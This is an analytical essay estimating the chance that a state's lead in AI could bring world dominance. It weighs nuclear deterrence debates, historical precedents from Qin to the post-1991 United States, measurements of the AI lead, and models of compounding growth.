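A forecaster who counts only the differences that hinder dominance can make the starting estimate look far too high. Suppose the forecaster starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and decides that nationalism, the new sources of wealth and the norm against conquest each halve the odds. The estimate falls to 3%. If the lack of outside powers and the shorter effective distances each double the odds, it rises to 11%. If they each triple the odds instead, it rises to 22%, slightly above where it started.

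These multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But some of the differences make dominance more likely and others make it less likely, so the fact that the world has changed does not by itself lower the estimate. A critic who wants a lower figure has to argue that the obstacles to dominance have grown more than the old safeguards have weakened.

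## Whether nuclear weapons put today's world outside the historical class

No earlier state system had anything like nuclear weapons. In those systems, the side that won a war could usually impose its terms because the loser could no longer hurt it. When Rome took Carthage in 146 BC, no surviving Carthaginian force could destroy Rome. A nuclear-armed state could lose its army, navy and air force and still destroy its enemy's largest cities within the hour.

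To have this second-strike capability, a state must ensure that no surprise attack could destroy all its weapons. The United States keeps its weapons in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Very few weapons need to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

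The historical base rates count cases in which one state gained control of others, usually by defeating them or threatening to. If defeating a rival no longer brings control over it, those cases are weak evidence about the present.

### The nuclear revolution and its critics

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the argument most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He reasoned that once two states can each retaliate after any attack, neither can win a war against the other in any useful sense. He expected peace between such states, few crises, an easily defended status quo, and political outcomes that depended very little on which side had more weapons.

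Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, summarised this view in a March 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They said that in a contest between nuclear states, the side that cares more about the dispute, and will run a greater risk of nuclear war over it, tends to prevail, even against a more powerful state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on matters the Russian government considers vital.

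Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reply that a state can lose its second-strike capability. In 2006, they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. In 2017, they argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making arsenals in general easier to destroy. On their account, nuclear states kept competing for allies, territory and better weapons because they knew a stalemate might not last. Jervis regarded much of that competition as a mistake.

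Both sides can cite the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that from the 1960s to the 1980s the Navy tracked these submarines better than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy's success supports Lieber and Press, since the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But Jervis's argument requires only that the United States could not destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack, and the Navy never tracked the submarines well enough to make such an attack possible.

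Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long thought it worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This view is known as damage limitation.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the attacker's confidence matters. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* a fixed cost of acting. A strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

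*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1:

| Chance of complete success | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

With a 10% chance of success, the gain would have to be nine times the damage of a nuclear war, while with a 99% chance, a gain of a fiftieth of that damage would be enough. Deterrence could weaken a great deal before any state could be sure of disarming a rival. The formula treats every failure as equally bad, as most academics do. A government that believed in damage limitation would use a smaller *D* for a nearly complete success, and the threshold would fall sooner.

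*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the formula to contrast the nuclear standoff with a race to build AI as capable as people in every field. It concludes that deterrence fails in the AI race because the loser has no credible way to retaliate. But this conclusion follows from its assumption that the winner would dominate the loser completely in every domain. That assumption implies that AI could overcome a nuclear arsenal, which Jervis's followers would dispute.

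### The record since 1945

Nine states have nuclear weapons. By the end of 2026, the United States will have had them for 81 years, Russia (counting the Soviet Union) for 77, Britain for 74, France for 66, China for 62, Israel for about 59, India and Pakistan for 28 each, and North Korea for 20. That makes 495 state-years. Dating India's arsenal from its first nuclear explosion in 1974, instead of its 1998 tests, would add 24. Counting South Africa, which built a few weapons and then dismantled them, would add about ten more.

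Nobody has conquered any of these states while it had nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit for the chance of conquest is 3/495, or about 0.6% per state per year. A constant annual risk of 0.6% would give a state about a 45% chance of being conquered within a century.

The count is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. At the rough rate of violent state death calculated earlier for 1816 to 1945 (0.74% a year), we would expect 3.7 conquests in 495 state-years, with a 2.5% chance of none. At the rate for all states after 1945 (0.026% a year), we would expect 0.13, with an 88% chance of none. Nuclear states have therefore fared much better than states did before 1945, but we can't tell from the count whether they have fared better than non-nuclear states did over the same period. Several nuclear states, including the United States, Russia and China, would also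 have been very hard to conquer without nuclear weapons.

The best evidence for deterrence is therefore how states have behaved in particular crises and wars. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give deterrence a central role in explaining why the superpowers avoided total war. Some states have attacked nuclear powers, but with limited aims. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Neither attack threatened the nuclear state's existence as seriously as a bid for AI dominance would.

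### Why the upper limit is too low

The rule of three treats the 495 state-years as independent, but they all come from one world with broadly the same technology. If Russia's submarines were safe in 1995 because nobody could find submarines in the deep ocean, then Britain's and France's were safe that year for the same reason, and counting them separately adds very little evidence.

The next table shows how the upper limit changes with the unit. It uses the exact version of the rule, which solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, the chance of conquest per observation at which *n* observations without a conquest would happen only 5% of the time. The four generations of technology are roughly early bombers and missiles, accurate missiles with several warheads each, the undersea tracking of the later Cold War, and the precise weapons and sensors that followed it.

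| Independent observation | Number | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| One state for one year | 495 | 0.6% per state per year |
| One calendar year since the first Soviet test in 1949 | 77 | 3.8% per year |
| One generation of weapons technology | 4 | 53% per generation |
| The whole nuclear era | 1 | 95% per era |

Which row to use depends on the question. For the risk to France next year with roughly today's technology, an estimate between the first two rows seems reasonable. Whether AI will make arsenals vulnerable is a question about a change in technology, so only the last two rows apply, and another thousand state-years observed under present conditions would not help much in answering it.

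Some of the 495 state-years also belong to states whose arsenals were probably vulnerable. China had only a handful of weapons after its first test in 1964, and North Korea's early arsenal was tiny. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack then, or in the years after the test when a strike might still have worked. Those years are poor evidence that second-strike capability protects states, but they show that a stronger state does not always attack when it has the chance. If AI made a rival's arsenal vulnerable, it would likewise matter whether the stronger state chose to attack.

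### The Soviet collapse

In December 1991, the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Nobody had conquered it, so a count of conquests stays at zero. But if we count any case in which a nuclear-armed rival ceases to exist as a state, the count becomes 1 in 495. With Jeffreys' prior, the estimated rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3% a year.

The Soviet Union collapsed largely because of economic decline, nationalism in its republics and a struggle within its leadership. Its nuclear weapons could not prevent this because there was no attacker to retaliate against. A state with a large lead in AI might try to cause a similar collapse in a rival through economic pressure or propaganda. If it acted slowly enough, the rival's government might never prefer nuclear war to the next small loss.

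Russia kept the Soviet arsenal and its own foreign policy after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the result was unipolarity rather than hegemony. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", but permanent unipolarity would fall short of AI dominance.

### What AI would have to change

Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for AI to bring a decisive military advantage. First, the gain in military power must be very rapid, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. Second, the leader must undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, because, they argue, an advantage is not decisive if a rival can still deter the leader after the AI exists.

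In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) state the second condition as a requirement that expected harm fall below the level the leader would consider unacceptable. They write that it is "not at all clear" this will be possible.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to undermine retaliation. The leader could find and destroy all the rival's weapons, intercept the missiles that survived, or disrupt the command systems the rival's government uses to order a launch. AI might help with the first by combining data from many sensors, the second by designing cheaper interceptors, and the third by finding flaws in software.

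The three are more powerful together. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. Adding a missile defence with a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile raises the chance that none gets through to about 90%. But real outcomes would not be independent. A decoy or software fault that saved one launcher might save twenty, so a failed attack could leave many launchers intact. A single submarine may also carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

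### The case that AI could do it

Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that states that have AI far beyond human ability will have "complete dominance over those who don't". Hendrycks and colleagues say more cautiously that such AI might make its owner as overwhelming to rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, mainly because it would speed up all military innovation, including inventions nobody has yet thought of. The Aztecs had no means of attacking Spain, so the comparison leaves out retaliation. But if some unforeseen weapon could disable a nuclear arsenal, studying today's methods of disabling one would not reveal it.

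The most detailed recent argument is in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which claims that disarming a nuclear rival has always been physically possible but too expensive. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much to keep up. If AI did most of the design and engineering for one side only, that side could afford huge systems of satellites and interceptors. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

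On Pimpale's figures, though, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His example of a reversed ratio has a $100,000 interceptor, which requires a hundredfold cut. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending at the two rocket-launch companies whose accounts he gives. If AI removed those costs completely, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require manufacturing and launching to become several times cheaper. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products because of their heavy paperwork and costly security-cleared staff, but he does not estimate them.

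AI could also make an arsenal that is safe today vulnerable within a single procurement cycle, if methods of detection improve much faster than states can replace what they are hiding. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines until late this century. Before the last of the twelve had made its first patrol, undersea sensing would have reached a level otherwise expected fifty years after the class retires. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

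Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold speed-up as an illustration, not a forecast. None of the senior national security officials and experts they interviewed was confident that they could predict the effects of AI. The calculation also assumes that faster research leads to working equipment across the oceans, but that equipment would still have to be manufactured, deployed and maintained.

### The case that deterrence survives

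In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz doubts that knowing where a weapon is would be enough to destroy it. A mobile launcher can move while the attacker relays its position and a missile or bomb travels towards it. Tracking submarines across the oceans would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. An attacker would have to succeed at all of this against an enemy actively hiding its weapons, and Horowitz thinks most would hesitate.

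Horowitz limits his argument to AI designed for specific tasks and excludes AI that could solve new problems by itself. He accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume, and that some uses of AI, taken to their limit, would probably undermine second-strike capability "for some countries". His argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that better data analysis alone will expose every arsenal, but it applies much less to the rapid progress that Aschenbrenner expects.

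James Fearon and Edward Geist, both connected with RAND, an American policy research organisation, go further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's argument, from a 2025 RAND volume, that states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even AI far beyond human ability would struggle to overcome. Lalwani cites Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Winter-Levy adds that Geist thinks some of the search problems may take too much computation for even extremely advanced AI to solve, though Winter-Levy himself would not go that far.

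Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the defender's task is much easier than the attacker's, because the attacker needs near certainty about every weapon and the defender needs only to create doubt. Many countermeasures are simple, such as camouflage, decoys, and trucks that drive faster. A state could adopt these in months, so the decades it takes to replace a submarine do not determine how fast it can respond. Winter-Levy also mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

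Disrupting a state's nuclear command may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders did not respond, although Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. These arrangements protect deterrence but raise the risk of accidental war.

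Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast progress could overturn much of this. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals adapt. If a state suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects, its rivals might not notice, and so would have no reason to hide their weapons better. New satellites and interceptors would be much easier to notice. The case for deterrence is therefore strongest against the large construction programme that Pimpale describes, and weakest against a software breakthrough that needs no new equipment.

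Even a state with the means to disarm a rival might not use them. It could not rehearse the attack, and its leader would have to trust an AI system to have found every weapon. Lalwani doubts that a president would do so without question. The United States declined to attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

A state able to disarm its rivals might only need to threaten them. Pimpale suggests that such a state would have enormous bargaining power without firing anything. But a rival has to believe the threat, and the leading state may have to reveal something about its methods to be believed. Once the rival knows that its submarines can be found, it can change how they operate or put its other forces on higher alert. If the leading state keeps its methods secret, it can still strike, but it gains little from threatening to.

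With nuclear weapons, a failed attack could also destroy both sides, an outcome that no ancient system faced. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a groundless fear of being disarmed might make states quick to launch in a crisis. A count of how often one state achieved dominance would record a nuclear war that left nobody in control as a failed bid, the same as a bid that ended in a minor defeat.

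### Which past cases remain comparable

The reference class depends on whether a leader in AI could remove its rivals' ability to retaliate:

| What happens to rivals' arsenals | Comparable cases | What happened in them |
|---|---|---|
| They remain secure, and rivals resist control | Relations among nuclear states since 1949 | No conquests, and little coercion on vital matters |
| They become vulnerable | Conquest and hegemony before 1945 | Hegemony or empire began at a rate of 12% per century in the ancient Near East and 40% in East Asia |
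| They remain secure, but the leader dominates in other ways | Control of non-nuclear states, and pressure on nuclear ones short of war | Mixed |

If nuclear arsenals remain secure, historical rates of conquest do not apply to today's world, because they come from contests in which the loser could not destroy the winner. More evidence about Assyria or Qin would not change that.

If arsenals become vulnerable, the historical rates may become relevant again, because the most important reason for excluding the older cases would be gone. The rates still would not apply automatically, because nationalism, the lack of outside powers and the other differences between past and present systems would remain.

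The third row corresponds to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, which has precedents. The Soviet Union controlled the foreign policy of much of eastern Europe, whose states had no nuclear weapons. In 1956, the United States made Britain withdraw from Egypt by refusing to support the pound during a run on it, although Britain had tested a nuclear bomb four years earlier. But Britain was an ally and its survival was not at stake. Winter-Levy offers North Korea as a counterexample. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output but very limited ability to coerce it on matters it cares about.

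These cases suggest that a leading state could make nuclear-armed rivals give way on some issues but could not make them surrender control of their foreign policy. The share of the world outside its control would depend on which state led. If the United States led, that share would include the other eight nuclear states, which have about 42% of the world's population. Controlling every other state might count as hegemony under Kaufman and colleagues' looser rule, but not under Wilkinson's, and it would not be AI dominance.

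The forecaster still needs a probability that AI will make arsenals vulnerable, and can get a rough one by treating each generation of weapons technology since 1945 as a trial. On Jervis's reading, none of the four generations gave one superpower a usable way to disarm the other. Under Jeffreys' prior, zero successes in four trials gives a 10% chance that the next generation will. Lieber and Press would probably count the American advantage over Russia around 2006 as a success, and one success in four gives 30%. Both figures assume that AI is a change of the same kind as the earlier ones. Aschenbrenner would say that it is much larger, while Horowitz would point out that the obstacles to disarming an opponent are only partly about computing.

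Suppose, generously, that the old rates would apply in full once arsenals became vulnerable, that AI is the next such change and comes early in the century, and that dominance is otherwise impossible. If the chance of vulnerability is 10%, the chance of dominance is about 1% to 4% per century, depending on whether the forecaster uses the rate for the Near East or East Asia. If the chance of vulnerability is 30%, the chance of dominance is about 4% to 12%. Jervis's disagreement with Lieber and Press therefore changes the estimate by a factor of three, about as much as the choice between the two ancient regions.

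## Which past conditions most resemble a lead in AI

The rates for the ancient Near East and East Asia cover leading states of every kind, including some that led only because they were larger than their neighbours. A country ahead in AI would lead because of a technology, which its rivals could learn. The next step is to count how many past states with a comparable advantage came to dominate.

How closely a past lead resembles one in AI depends on five features: its size, how long it lasts compared with the time the leader needs to use it, how quickly rivals copy the leader, whether the lead compounds, and whether the leader wants to dominate. A four-year lead is long enough for a one-year war but not for a ten-year one. A lead compounds when having it makes it grow, as when conquered farmland feeds a larger army.

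The timing of copying matters as much as its speed. Kaufman and colleagues explain that balance-of-power theory predicts states will copy a leader more as hegemony becomes more likely, which should help prevent hegemony. Theories of hegemony also predict that the leader's methods will spread, but only after it has become dominant.

### Qin, 356–221 BC

The Chinese kingdom of Wei reformed before its neighbour Qin, in the late fifth century BC, and used its new strength to take land from Qin. In 356 BC, Shang Yang, a minister who had previously worked in Wei, began similar reforms in Qin and took them further. Qin registered its households, conscripted its peasants, and rewarded soldiers with rank and land for killing enemies. It conquered the other six major states between 230 and 221 BC, finishing 135 years after its reforms began.

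Rivals therefore had several generations to copy Qin, and they sometimes fought back successfully. In 296 BC, a coalition of three states invaded Qin and forced it to return land. But no coalition lasted. Kaufman and colleagues take one explanation from the political scientist Victoria Hui, who wrote their book's chapter on ancient China. A rising state can reward individual opponents for staying out of a war or changing sides. Qin, for example, made peace with distant states while it attacked nearby ones. These tactics work best when one state is already clearly the strongest, which is also when the others most need to unite.

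Qin's rulers were eager to use their lead, and it compounded because each conquest added land, grain and soldiers. In these respects it resembles the AI lead that Aschenbrenner expects, but it took far longer to become decisive. Wei's early success is also a warning that the first state to adopt a powerful method may not benefit most, so Qin could equally be a precedent for a country that is behind in AI today.

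### The Spanish conquests, 1519–1572

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can quickly conquer large regions even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He is mainly concerned with an AI system taking over, but the argument would also apply to a state with a modest lead in AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had over 200,000 inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. By 1572, Spain had complete control of the region.

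Native allies did most of the fighting in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards' skill at diplomacy, while historians such as Matthew Restall give much more weight to the allies' own aims. On either account, a state ahead in AI might not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined if it could recruit many other states. But Spain later broke its treaties with its allies, and governments that know this history may be slower to help.

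The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. A commenter on his essay cites estimates that diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. The commenter also points out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had immunity to these diseases. In Peru, smallpox killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

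Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also says that further reading did not change his overall opinion. Events in Mexico give some support to both sides. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, before smallpox struck the city, and he took it only after the epidemic. But smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, so it does not explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling them.

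Kokotajlo's best reply is his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted to control trade, not to rule the empires behind the ports, and he only partly succeeded. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and merchants kept using the Red Sea route.

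In the Spanish cases, the two sides also knew much less about each other than rivals in an AI race do. The Incas had never faced horses or guns, whereas the United States and China study each other's AI models within days of release. The surviving accounts also need some caution. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, so they had reasons to slant their accounts.

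### Britain in the nineteenth century

Britain's industrial lead is a closer match in one respect, because industrialisation, like AI, affected almost every part of the economy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. By 1913, its empire contained nearly a quarter of the world's population.

Britain could not turn this lead into control of other great powers. It fought Russia from 1854 to 1856 alongside France and the Ottoman Empire, but the peace left Russia independent. In 1864, it failed to stop Prussia and Austria from taking two duchies from Denmark. British governments mostly wanted to prevent any other state from dominating Europe, not to dominate it themselves.

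Rivals also learned British methods despite Britain's attempts to stop them. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but Samuel Slater carried the design of a cotton mill to the United States in 1789. By 1900, the United States had a larger share of world manufacturing than Britain, and by 1913 so did Germany. If AI spread through economies as gradually as these methods did, Katzke and Futerman would expect rivals to keep up in AI too.

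Britain's lead was enough to conquer much of India but not to control a great-power rival like Russia, which had a large army, a strong government and the means to buy or copy modern weapons. To dominate the world through AI, a state would have to succeed against rivals with these strengths.

### The United States after 1945 and after 1991

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. The weapon was the most powerful ever built, but the arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

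The United States considered giving up its nuclear advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one researcher thinks it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

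Secrecy did not protect the monopoly for long, because Soviet spies obtained information from inside the bomb project. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded AI developers would leak key ideas and their rivals would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. American intelligence also misjudged how long the lead would last. Just before the CIA learned that the Soviets had tested a bomb, it thought they would most likely do so in mid-1953. A government that overestimates its lead may wait too long to use it.

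American unipolarity after 1991 has lasted much longer. The United States has accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending for most of that time, and it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. But its lead did not compound. Its share of world output is still about a quarter, while China's has risen from about 2% to about 17%.

### How long the lead in AI is

The best public measures compare closed AI models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months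 and 7 points.

Many of the leading open-weight models, including the GLM and Kimi series, are Chinese, and the leading closed models are American, so the gap between the two kinds of model is a rough measure of the American lead over China. Companies in both countries may have better unreleased models, however. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

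These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose service may make the models perform worse.

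A lag in months also depends on how one measures it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each new open-weight model with the first closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4 months measures how much earlier a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score, not how long open-weight models will take to reach 60.

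The work that followers can do with their models also matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that attracted much attention in January 2025. But they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

The table compares the AI lead with the five precedents:

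| Lead | Size | Length | Copying by rivals | Compounding | Will to dominate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, 356–221 BC | Modest at first, later overwhelming | 135 years from reform to empire | Partial | Yes, through conquest | Strong | Universal empire for 15 years |
| Spain in the Americas, 1519–1572 | Better weapons, tiny numbers | Decades | Too slow | Yes, through allies and conquest | Strong | Conquest of two empires |
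| Britain, 19th century | Large | About a century | Took decades | Weak | Strong overseas, weak in Europe | Colonies, but no control of great powers |
| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Total, but in one weapon | 49 months | Four years, with help from spies | No | Weak | No dominance |
| US after 1991 | Large | 35 years so far | Took decades | No | Limited | Unipolarity |
| US lead in AI, 2026 | Moderate | About 4–8 months | Takes months | Possible | Disputed | Unknown |

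Even an eight-month lead is only about a sixth as long as the nuclear monopoly. A state's willingness to use its lead is harder to judge. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level ability. However, Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which need not involve a race to build such AI.

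### Whether a short lead could be enough

A lead of fixed length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If an AI developer's research output doubles every year, a four-month lead gives it 26% more output than its follower. If output doubles every month, the same lead gives it 16 times as much. In both cases, the follower reaches the leader's present level four months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage within those four months unless its lead grew.

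In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%.

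Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and computers and do not copy each other, but one has algorithms twice as efficient. Its relative lead grows only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the output of improvements by more than 1%. If the figure is 0.8%, the leader's efficiency grows at a rate 13% lower than the follower's, and the relative gap narrows. If it is 1.2%, the leader's growth rate is 15% higher and the gap widens.

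To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort, which is 1 because the two have grown at roughly the same rate. The second is the gain in capability from greater efficiency, which they put at 6.5 (doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points). The third is the increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The product exceeds 1 only if one more point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

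Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity actually increases by 9% for each point a model gains. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any benefit, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true increase below 9%, but they also think it is rising.

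Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.59, and steady progress would be about 1/(1 − 0.59), or 2.4, times as fast as without the feedback. An 8-point lead would also make the leader's research roughly twice as productive as the follower's. The leader has this advantage only if it keeps its best models to itself, since researchers at rival companies can otherwise use them too.

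Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. In one of the paper's examples, a model depends on two processes that each require computing power, and AI improves only one of them. If both require the same amount at the start, even cutting one to zero only halves the total. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. A country with many more chips could then keep a lead even after its rivals had copied its algorithms.

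Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. This would not necessarily make a country much better at building factories or weapons. But they warn that small gaps in technical skill between states could become large gaps in power.

Outsiders might not notice when AI improvements cross the threshold at which they start to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which describes this threshold with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, finds that it can be crossed before any acceleration is visible. The paper also finds that rapid progress can occur without such amplification, so fast progress alone is poor evidence that a lead is compounding.

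Economic growth could also make a lead compound, but more slowly. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a world in which AI and robots can do all work. An economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

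where *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of growth. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, starts at 4%:

| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

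Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's share would stay at 60%. Under this formula it reaches 98%, but most of the increase comes at the end, so the leader must first stay ahead for more than a decade. Faster growth would shorten this period. The formula cannot hold for long, because it makes output infinite after 16.7 years.

The leader also needs to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter would be 200%.

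This calculation is sensitive to the starting date. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 1% of world output in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. Its share rose roughly eightfold from 1500 but only threefold from 1700, and a threefold rise in the ratio would leave the United States with almost exactly half of world output.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. New kinds of robots would then come from German or Japanese factories, whose owners would learn how to make them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of allied countries is most likely to make that effort, perhaps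 by extending existing controls on chip exports.

A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would slow sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and so no human could be recruited to spy. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough and that months might be. This answers Ord's point about leaks from people, but not the problem that anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

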